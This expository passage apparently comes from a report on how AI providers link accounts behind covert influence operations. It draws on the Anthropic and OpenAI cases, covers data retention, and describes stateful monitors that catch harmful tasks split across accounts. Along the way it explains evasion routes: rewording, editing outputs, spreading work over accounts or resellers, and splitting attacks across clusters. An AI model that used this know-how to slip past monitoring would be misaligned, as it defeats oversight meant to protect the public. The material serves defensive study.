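A few matches also reveal little about how much of an outlet's material came from a model. For the four accounts that fed Russian state media, Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly, and headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti that differed slightly from Claude's version. It could not work out what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

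### Seventy news sites and one Claude account

The operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54002 ran about 70 invented news sites, each with its own X account. More than 250 other X accounts commented on the posts. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of fictitious journalists. Anthropic traced the operation to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

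The operation used only one Claude account, so Anthropic had no accounts to link on its own service and had to find out which websites belonged together. The sites' opinions would not have connected them, because the operation supported different political sides depending on who was paying, and sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic describes three kinds of evidence that the sites were connected.

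The strongest evidence is that the sites shared a single deployment, which is one published installation of a website's software. Whoever controls a deployment decides which sites run on it. A shared network address would be weaker evidence, because cheap hosting companies put many unrelated websites on one machine. Anthropic used the deployment to connect roughly 70 sites to one operator account, and it published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could look for it.

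A shared deployment doesn't by itself show that 70 sites are coordinated, because they could be unrelated clients of the same web design firm. But these sites also posed as independent local newsrooms with invented staff, and one automated process produced their articles. Every prompt specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

The registration dates are weaker evidence. The operators registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July of that year. If genuine news sites had registered their domains evenly over ten years, about 2% would have done so in any given ten weeks (10 ÷ 520), so a date inside the window would have a likelihood ratio of about 50. That is useful for checking a site already under suspicion, but a search of 100,000 unrelated news sites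 by date alone would return about 1,900 by chance.

The third kind of evidence is timing. On 11 September 2025 the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic doesn't say how many sites were involved. If five independent sites each published one article at a random minute of the day, the chance of all five publishing within three minutes of each other would be about one in ten billion (5 × (3 ÷ 1,440)⁴).

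However, real newspapers do not publish at random times. They often publish the same agency report almost simultaneously because their software does it automatically. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that about one in ten forwarded messages on Telegram were forwarded within roughly two minutes of the original. An agency feed could explain the speed on 11 September, but not why the articles differed in tone to suit different regions.

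Timing played a similar part in a case described in Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*. The security firm Graphika found 11 websites that published AI-generated summaries and translations from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The sites posted on the same schedule as CGTN, to the minute. A French government agency later identified 13 such sites and concluded that CGTN managed them. The matching schedule shows where the material came from, but it doesn't prove that CGTN ran the sites, because anyone can program a website to republish a broadcaster's material as it appears.

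Anthropic could not establish who had paid for the articles in GTG-54002. The network's 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo typically supported the country's government, and Anthropic thought the activity might reflect the interests of customers with a stake in the conflict. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

In Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026), the Kinshasa fact-checker Hobab Watukalusu said that he and his colleagues had not recognised the operation's full extent before the report. They would have learned little from checking one suspicious article, because the sites published in 20 languages and took conflicting political positions.

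If the agency had spread its work over ten Claude accounts with different phone numbers, payment cards and prompts, the provider could still have linked them because articles from all ten would have appeared on the same installation.

### From one output to other accounts

Neither company publishes its search procedure, but the cases suggest a five-step loop. Suppose a provider has found one of the five accounts belonging to the person who manages the hundred fake profiles.

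1. An investigator picks distinctive outputs, such as a comment in which the nurse says her night shift "barely covers the kettle".
2. She searches public platforms for that phrase and finds it on a profile on X.
3. She repeats the search with other outputs and collects the 12 profiles that posted them.
4. She looks for further traces that these profiles share. All 12 date from the same week and link to the same little-known news site, and so do 40 other profiles.
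5. She returns to the provider's own records and searches them for the texts that the 40 profiles posted. Some of the texts came from two accounts she had not suspected.

The last step can link accounts that share no access data and no prompt template, but only if the provider still has the outputs or records derived from them. It also helps correct mistakes from the fourth step. A real pensioner who joined X in the same week and likes the same news site might be among the 40, but her posts won't match anything in the records. The lack of a match doesn't prove her innocence, since the manager may have written some posts himself, but it leaves no good reason to add her to the cluster.

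OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram and widened from there. Many of the posts promoted the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The people who used ChatGPT to write these posts were very likely in Russia.

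ChatGPT had not written the site's articles, so searching them for its outputs would have found nothing. Investigators instead compared a sample of 36 articles with the rest of the web and found that 34 were copies. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. A text about German politics referred to the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the text was probably machine-translated from one of them.

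The account histories showed that one user had asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and had repeatedly requested Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. Some of the channels also promoted the institute. Someone who requests both logos and activity summaries for a channel probably works for whoever runs it, though an outside analyst might request the summaries alone.

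As the inquiry widened, it reached more people whose role was unclear. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. They may have been knowing partners or may have believed that the institute was genuine.

### Finding coordinated accounts on social networks

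The search for further shared traces draws on extensive research on social networks. The central assumption of this research, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), is that legitimate users normally show some individuality, so a group without it may be coordinated. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applies a framework that Pacheco and colleagues published in 2021. The framework connects each account to the hashtags, links, texts, images and retweeted accounts that it shared, then connects any two accounts whose items overlap unusually.

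The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusual. Two very active accounts will share many popular hashtags even if their owners have never heard of each other. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, handle this by comparing each pair with chance. They first calculate a similarity score that gives rare items more weight. Then they assign items at random to accounts with the same levels of activity, drawing popular items more often, and count how often these random pairs score at least as high. With 100,000 random draws, the result for a pair is:

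p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high) ÷ 100,001

A small p means that chance rarely produces such a high similarity. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The p was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose overlap was therefore no more than chance would produce. A rule that flagged every pair above 0.7 would have flagged both.

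The version of the method that was most accurate on average multiplied the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results across all of an account's partners. As with the likelihood ratios in the worked example about China, this multiplication is strictly valid only if the signals are independent, so Silva and colleagues use the products only to rank accounts, not as probabilities.

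They tested this on nine operations that Twitter had already identified. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random account from the operation would rank as more suspicious than a random ordinary account, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.75. One Venezuelan operation scored 1.0, while one Iranian operation scored 0.34, meaning ordinary accounts usually ranked as more suspicious than the Iranian ones.

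Many accounts also post too little for the method to score. In another Iranian operation, only 227 of 2,519 accounts had shared enough material. An operator with many rarely used profiles would be hard to catch this way.

Analysts can also look for links between accounts in the software that sends their posts. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, studied 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, when the platform still recorded which app had sent each tweet. They found that operators in 12 apparently unrelated campaigns had used 48 apps whose names began with "erased" followed by a number, probably because they rented the same posting service. Considering app use improved detection modestly. But an analyst who treated a shared app as proof of a single campaign would have merged all 12, just as a shared reseller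 can make unrelated customers of an AI company look connected.

### When every post is different

Researchers mostly developed these methods on campaigns that repeated the same links, hashtags or sentences, but AI models make such repetition easy to avoid. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how this affects detection, using the AI-written campaigns they planted among real Telegram channels.

| Signal | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
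|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.0 when channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53 when each rewords it |
| Synchronised posting | 0.95–0.97 when they post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.0 when posts carry the same link | No better than guessing without links |
| Similar meaning | 1.0 with four campaign posts per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vaguely worded post a day |

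The scores in the last cell would have been of little use to an investigator, even though they look good. Among the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious, on average no more than one belonged to the campaign. The others were ordinary channels that resembled each other, often because they relayed the same news sources. For one of these quiet campaigns, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of its channels also flagged about 17% of the ordinary channels.

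An AI provider is in a better position than these detectors, which compare published posts with one another and so fail when the posts differ. The provider compares each post with its own record of what the model wrote, and that record includes every variation. The seven "Fish Food" tweets came from one prompt and all had different texts, yet OpenAI matched six of them exactly. Variation by the model doesn't defeat this comparison unless somebody edits the text afterwards or rewrites it with another company's model.

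Similar behaviour can also expose accounts whose texts vary. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examined a network of automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. Each account could pass as normal on its own, and the accounts' content changed more than that of human users. But the accounts posted and interacted with other content in very similar ways, presumably because the same software ran them.

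Many operators still don't bother with variation. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied coordinated Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X and found mostly crude automation. X had suspended 710,595 of the 734,173 accounts, or 96.79%. This is weak reassurance about political campaigns, because political claims made up 0.038% of the posts.

### Edited text, private channels and restricted data

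As with prompt templates, small edits can break an exact match. In a case named "No Bell", which began with a lead from Meta, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that was used to write articles about African politics and probably belonged to somebody in Russia. A Ghanaian news site published one of the articles after somebody removed the em-dashes, apparently to hide that an AI had written it. The edit garbled the text, but investigators could still find it by searching for shorter phrases.

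Editing is less likely to change an article's byline than its wording, so bylines can help link articles. Many of the "No Bell" articles were credited to "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he existed. The shared byline connects the articles, but it isn't enough to establish that the same ChatGPT user wrote all of them.

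Searches also find only public material. The fake activist in GTG-84006 talked to his contacts in private messages, which search engines don't cover. Posts in closed groups are equally hard to find, and a public post may be gone before anyone looks for it. An investigator who finds no match therefore can't conclude that nobody used the text.

Even public posts have become harder to collect. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. X has also removed information about which app sent each post, so Pote and colleagues could not repeat their study on current campaigns. A person can still search for one phrase by hand, but finding 40 profiles that share a creation date and a set of links requires bulk data.

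Some governments are pressing for more access to social media data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's terms barred independent collection of public data, for example by scraping (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had 90 working days to remedy the problems with researchers' access (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In Britain, an expert taskforce has recommended clearer rules on scraping, standard ways for users to donate their own data and an independent body to manage access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

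These measures are meant for researchers, and investigators at an AI company may not qualify. The company can instead send its matches to the social network, which can check whether the accounts that posted them also share phone numbers or login addresses.

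## How long records are kept, and what each linking method needs

OpenAI reported on the "Stop News" operation in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described a case of recidivism, the return of a banned operator through new accounts. These accounts mostly wrote texts for social media and for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before. The operators had been unusually keen on AI-generated images in 2024 but now made few, and they wrote scripts for short videos, some with an AI-generated newsreader made with another company's tools. The French agency VIGINUM also noticed the fall in images and dated it from the publication of Meta's and OpenAI's reports on the operation. The audience stayed small, with 172 followers on the main X account.

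OpenAI doesn't explain how it recognised the operators, but it must have had some record of their first appearance, though not necessarily their prompts. Even if OpenAI had deleted every prompt and answer after 30 days, it would still have had its own published report, with the names of the fake outlets. Some new accounts asked for advertisements for "Newstop Africa", and that name alone would have linked them to the earlier operation. The accounts also wrote advertisements for Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites. The earlier activity had the same mixture, which OpenAI could have recorded in one sentence of a case file.

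The main loss would be the texts from any accounts that OpenAI overlooked in 2024. If investigators had discovered another of the operation's websites in 2025, they could not have searched the previous year's outputs for the accounts that wrote its articles. Deletion mostly helps operators nobody has noticed yet, because a provider that keeps its case files keeps most of what it knows about the operations it has caught.

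Providers can also use case files to link operations across companies. OpenAI linked the commercial persona service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had closed the year before. To make the comparison, OpenAI needed Anthropic's report and its own saved records of A2Z.

### What the providers keep

Retention is how long a provider keeps prompts, outputs, account data or records derived from them. The rules in the table cover prompts and outputs, and most date from 2026.

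| Service | Ordinary conversations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Claude apps for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged conversations: up to 2 years; their safety scores: up to 7 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | The same limits for flagged conversations |
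| Claude's strongest models | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default | 72 hours if the user turns activity off; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No identifiable data for approved customers |
| Google Cloud | Only suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Everything, up to 30 days, for "Advanced AI" models |

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep a deleted chat beyond 30 days for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's API rules allow longer retention when reasonably necessary to protect the company's services or a third party from harm. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes, recorded the same wording for workplace accounts on 28 May 2026. Evidence of an influence operation could plausibly meet that test, but in the API someone has to spot it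 within the first 30 days.

Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. It may therefore hold a score that marks a conversation as a violation for up to five years after deleting the conversation, when nobody could read the text to find out whether the classifier was wrong. Keeping flagged material longer also helps little against persuasion campaigns, because a request for ten comments about electricity prices contains nothing for a classifier to flag.

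Anthropic's documentation for developers isn't entirely consistent. *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, but for the standard rules it refers readers to the commercial policy, which has a 30-day retention period.

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required retention for what it calls covered models. The list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* had grown to six by November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. But an influence operator doesn't need the strongest model to write a tired nurse's complaint about her power bill, and can use an older Claude model instead. Customers whose agreements rule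 out retention can keep using older models on those terms.

Google's rules depend heavily on the product. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, updated in April 2026, sets a 55-day retention period for Gemini API prompts, context and answers. Google Cloud, which serves larger businesses, logs only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, and customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. Harmless-looking requests are therefore not logged for abuse monitoring there unless the customer uses an "Advanced AI" model, a group that includes Claude Fable and Mythos. For the Gemini app, Google's default retention period is 18 months. The 72-hour and three-year limits come from Google (2025), and Terms.Law (2026), an automated policy check, still found them in June 2026.

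When customers use a model through a cloud platform, the company that makes the model may not hold the records. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data for Claude, so Anthropic's rules apply, and customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription. Microsoft uses a separate system to monitor the other models it hosts for abuse. On Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays in Amazon's environment. An operator with one account at Anthropic and another at Amazon could therefore leave records in two places.

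The copies that last longest are often the least useful for linking accounts. Google keeps Gemini chats for three years if reviewers have read them, but first disconnects them from the user's account. If the user agrees, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years to train its models. An investigator who found a published tweet in such a store would learn that the model had written it, but not which user had requested it.

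### The chats OpenAI had to preserve

In 2025 a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers forced OpenAI to keep much more than its own rules allowed. The publishers wanted to examine what ChatGPT had written. In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order "wholesale preservation of the output log data", but on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

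OpenAI objected to the preservation order and lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete their chats because they had used them to infringe copyright.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to most API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and it had no effect on API customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

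The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with about 90 web domains listed by the publishers suing it, many of them small news sites. OpenAI searched for accounts connected with those domains, as influence investigators do when they trace a fake news site to the customer who writes its articles.

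OpenAI stored the chats preserved under the order in a separate system. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations, so the order didn't give the company's threat investigators older chats to search.

### What each method needs

Different linking methods need different records. The periods below are rough estimates, since some operators change their habits every week and others never do.

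| Method | Data needed | How long the data stay useful | Can something replace the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account graph | Phone numbers, payment cards, network addresses, login times | A year or more for cards and phone numbers; often only days or weeks for network addresses | It needs no text, and hashed identifiers work |
| Exact template match | The fixed part of each prompt | Until the operator edits it | Yes, a hash |
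| Semantic clustering | The meaning of each request | As long as the campaign keeps its themes, often months | Yes, a vector |
| Summaries | What the user did in each session | Months, if the workflow stays the same | Yes, once a model has written the summary |
| Matching to public posts | Outputs, their dates and the accounts that requested them | Until somebody finds the posts, sometimes more than a year | Partly, hashes of short phrases |

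Thirty days is a short time to keep records for the last method. The Bangladeshi operator scheduled videos on YouTube at least a month ahead, so a provider that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the scripts before the public could see the videos. Fact-checkers may then take several more months to notice the videos.

A short window also hides slow operations. Suppose the Bangladeshi operator had spread the 100 batches over a year, using the 29 accounts one after another. With 30 days of logs, the provider would hold about eight batches at any time, from three or four accounts. The earlier example's rule, which flagged a template only when at least three accounts shared it, would barely detect this operation. If the same work took two years, the logs would often cover only two accounts and the rule would usually fail.

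Storing longer records of everybody's text would solve this, but so might storing something smaller.

#### Hashes

The provider can delete a prompt, keep its hash (a short code) and check whether later prompts produce the same one. This works well for a program that sends an identical template every day, but any edit breaks the match. The short lists of numbers used in near-duplicate matching tolerate some editing. Reviewers can't reconstruct the prompt from either kind of record, so they can't tell whether the template asked for fake voters or for product descriptions.

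Matching to public posts is harder, because people edit texts before they publish them. In the "No Bell" case, somebody removed the em-dashes from an article, so a hash of the whole article would not have matched the published version. The provider could instead hash every five-word sequence. A 25-word tweet has 21 of these sequences, and changing one word in the middle affects five of them, so the other 16 still match.

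However, keeping these overlapping hashes exposes the text nearly as much as keeping the tweet itself. Suppose a thief guesses that a 25-word tweet begins "as a nurse I can't" and finds the hash of those five words in the stolen data. He then knows four of the five words in the next sequence and can try every word in a 50,000-word dictionary as the fifth. Recovering the other 20 words this way takes at most a million attempts, which a computer can make in about a second.

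A provider can prevent this by mixing a secret number, called a key, into the calculation. A thief without the key can't test guesses. The provider still can, so it could answer a court that asked which account wrote a particular post. If the provider destroys the key every month and creates a new one, nobody can test guesses against the old codes. But the same template will then produce different codes in May and June, so the provider can't use them to match templates across months.

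#### Vectors and summaries

An embedding vector changes little when a text is reworded, but it doesn't reliably preserve details such as an unusual spelling or a demand for exactly 15 headlines. Vectors from different embedding models can't be compared, so a provider that upgrades its model has to recompute the old vectors from the original texts, which it may already have deleted. A vector isn't anonymous, because a model trained for the purpose can reconstruct much of a short text from it.

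A summary is the most useful substitute for the original when a human has to review it, because it is readable. But once the original is gone, nobody can recover what the summary left out or check whether it was fair. If investigators learn in December that a campaign always misspells the same hashtag, they can't look for the mistake in summaries from June that left hashtags out.

#### Why substitutes can still be personal data

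The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, including by combining it with other records. If a provider replaces text with a hash, vector or summary and stores that beside an account number, it can still look up the customer, so for that provider the record is still personal data. The provider can't link accounts without knowing which account each record came from. Replacing the text does reduce what a thief or a curious employee can learn.

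### The argument over keeping more

The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires, but it sets no number of days. A provider can readily justify keeping evidence about an account it is investigating. Keeping the conversations of millions of innocent people because a few might become useful is much harder to justify, particularly as requests for political comments can reveal political opinions, which the GDPR specially protects.

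Providers can answer that they have a legitimate purpose for keeping records. OpenAI's European privacy policy, for example, lists preventing misuse among its reasons for monitoring content. But that purpose doesn't establish how long providers need to keep records. To justify a year rather than a month, a provider would need to show how often it solved cases using records more than a month old. The published case reports don't include that information, although the companies could easily collect it.

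Retention may also discourage legitimate political speech. Someone who wants help with a leaflet against her own government has reason to hesitate if the provider will keep the draft, her network address and her payment details for a year. ChatGPT already keeps her conversations until she deletes them, but she has no control over a monitoring log. Investigators are looking only for covert campaigns, but that doesn't help her much if she uses a pseudonym, because someone running a hundred fake profiles also hides their identity.

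The longer a provider keeps conversations, the more data a thief could steal or a court could demand. If traffic is steady, a provider that keeps conversations for a year holds about 12 times as much data as it would if it kept them for 30 days. In the copyright case, OpenAI warned that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach, The Decoder reported.

The same case illustrated the legal risk. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI had to make 20 million available, from users who had nothing to do with the dispute, after a process meant to remove identifying details. OpenAI also says that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in other litigation.

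Security controls make theft and snooping less likely, but they don't prevent a court from ordering a provider to disclose its records. Anthropic, for example, says that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations of business customers who use covered models, and that every access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter.

The security argument for keeping records is that providers need to compare requests over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it cannot catch misuse that spreads over many sessions and accounts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic expected its retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but considered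 it essential.

This is a strong argument for keeping some records, but a weaker one for keeping everybody's full text. A defensible compromise would keep full text for a month or two, access data and keyed template codes for about a year, and complete case files for confirmed operations. That would be enough to recognise "Stop News" when it returned and to detect the slow Bangladeshi schedule. The provider would lose most late discoveries from public posts, because phrase hashes reveal too much to be kept far longer than the text. That loss seems reasonable for influence operations, since most reach few people. Providers might accept a different balance for attacks on hospitals or work on weapons.

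### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. Banks, hospitals and law firms want it because they handle other people's confidential information. The exceptions and the data that remains matter most for linking, and both vary.

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) agreement removes customer content from the abuse logs, but the company treats account, billing and usage data as a separate category. Much of the graph linking accounts could therefore survive. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* describes a process that also clears network addresses and Google account IDs before logging, so those logs can't be used to link accounts. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under a ZDR agreement.

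The remaining safety checks have so far looked at one interaction at a time, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The manager's ten requests for comments would pass all of them. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing that looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under keys only the customer holds. Automated systems examine it there, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

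The difference soon narrowed. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can also keep the monitored data in the customer's own cloud account, and it temporarily offered ZDR on some covered models to eligible customers. By November OpenAI's API rules listed Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up the necessary storage.

Both systems work better for a bank worried about a stolen password than for a provider looking for covert propaganda. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff then investigate. If the customer is an advertising agency that runs fake news sites, the alert warns the people behind the operation. OpenAI receives an alert and can act on it, but its staff can't read the text, so they couldn't tell the manager of the fake profiles from the volunteers at the consumer group. The customer may share material in an appeal,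 but a dishonest customer can do so selectively.

Anthropic's announcement lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials among the things its system looks for, but not influence operations. Neither company's announcement explains whether the system compares content held by different customers. Without such a comparison, an operator with accounts at five businesses would look like five separate cases.

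OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read conversations that its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, and it is doubtful whether a batch of political comments counts as a severe risk.

### Resellers that hide their users

The gap is larger when the customer is a company that sells access to others. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend ZDR on covered models to their own eligible business customers. In either case, the provider may see many users' traffic as one large account, with no stored text. Because end-user identifiers are optional, it may also have no way to tell those users apart.

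If the manager of the hundred profiles subscribes to a writing app built on such an account, the app's developer could link his sessions, because it knows his email address and payment card and may have his drafts. But the developer probably has no investigators, and it would lose a paying customer if it banned him. If he uses three apps, each developer sees only part of his work, and the provider that serves all three can't tell that the same person is using them.

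A provider could require developers who want zero data retention to send an identifier for each end user. The provider could then tell an app's users apart without learning who they are, though a dishonest developer could still invent the identifiers.

### What a check before deletion can recover

A provider has the full text of a conversation at least while it answers, and it can do several things in that time without storing the conversation.

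One method is to compare the request with a watch list from earlier cases. With a list that included "Newstop Africa", the fake outlets' web addresses and known templates, a provider could recognise the return of "Stop News" even under ZDR, because it would be storing information about the old operation and nothing about the current customer. A journalist's question about Newstop Africa would also match, so a person would have to check. If nobody at the provider is allowed to read the text, that person would have to ask the customer.

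The provider could also turn each template into a keyed code, keep only a count of the accounts that have used it, and raise an alert when the count reaches, say, ten. In the Bangladeshi case, if the operator had used the 29 accounts one after another, about 31 of the 100 batches would have passed before the tenth account appeared. The provider could then save new batches, if its agreement with the customer allowed that. It would also have to remember which accounts it had counted, to avoid counting any twice, so even this method stores some personal data. Whether a template code is customer content would depend on the contract.

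Finally, a model can score or summarise the request before the provider deletes the text. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from content, and a year of such scores takes up almost no space. But the scores cover only what the provider chose to measure at the time. If a fact-checker finds a fake news site six months later, the provider can't use them to identify which customer wrote its articles.

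## Experiments on monitors that pool requests across accounts

When the manager of the hundred fake profiles spreads his work over five accounts, each account's history reveals little. A stateful monitor, which judges a request together with earlier ones, could in principle connect the related requests. Researchers have built several such monitors and tested them on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests. None of these tests focuses on persuasion, so any lesson for influence operations is an inference. Most of the tasks come from hacking, biology and the work of office agents, and one study draws on general collections of harmful requests.

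### Pooling one user's requests

The simplest stateful monitor remembers what a single user has asked. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse, then had a weaker model break each one into smaller questions that look harmless. They trained a classifier on examples of these smaller questions and had it judge others one at a time. It rated a question from a harmful task as more suspicious than one from a harmless task 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

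Their monitor scores every prompt for suspicion and keeps up to 30 of a user's highest-scoring prompts, out of as many as 400. A model then reads the saved prompts together and decides whether to block the user. Accuracy on the same scale rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because a long run of harmless requests pushes older evidence out of the recent history. But false alarms rose considerably for every model when users mixed in many harmless requests.

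Brown and colleagues assume in their experiment that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one user. They concede that someone with several accounts might evade the monitor, though creating each account takes effort and stricter identity checks would make that harder.

Monitors can also raise alarms at the wrong time when all the evidence is in one place. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors that read a single run of an agent. Most caught 78–96% of the split-up harmful tasks, with false alarms on 10% of harmless runs. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 33–50% of cases. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, when the user might still have had an innocent purpose.

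### Clustering requests from many accounts

A year after the single-user study, its lead author and a partly new team built a monitor that ignores account boundaries. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a vector. The system compares this vector with the centres of the existing clusters, then adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one if none is close enough.
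3. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, whichever accounts sent them.
4. A language model reads the new request beside the stored ones and decides whether to refuse it. This happens only if the new request is fairly suspicious in itself or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set threshold.

Clio also groups conversations by meaning, but it sorts a finished sample, while this monitor has to produce a result before the model answers. To save time, the monitor compares each request with the cluster centres instead of every earlier request. With a million earlier requests in 5,000 clusters, that would mean 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

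Brown and colleagues took 50 hacking exercises and split each one among several AI agents, none of which was given the overall goal. They hid the agents' conversations among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False refusals |
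|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

The clustering monitor did better than the standard monitor in both settings. When set to catch 85% of campaigns in the heavier traffic, it wrongly refused 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor. But its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and the paper states that it "does not solve distributed cyber misuse".

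Even a low false refusal rate can interrupt more harmless conversations than there are harmful ones. One of the simulated streams contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false refusal rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations. Harmful campaigns probably account for much less than 1% of conversations in a real provider's traffic, so false refusals would outnumber harmful conversations by a wider margin.

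Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that varying the vocabulary could spread one attack across several neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks a group of related clusters instead of only the nearest. They also found ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms.

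The monitor also unexpectedly caught people who repeatedly tried to bypass a model's safety rules, because they reused variants of the same prompt under different user names. Similarly, in the Bangladeshi case, a shared batch format linked 29 accounts.

### Linking requests that do not resemble each other

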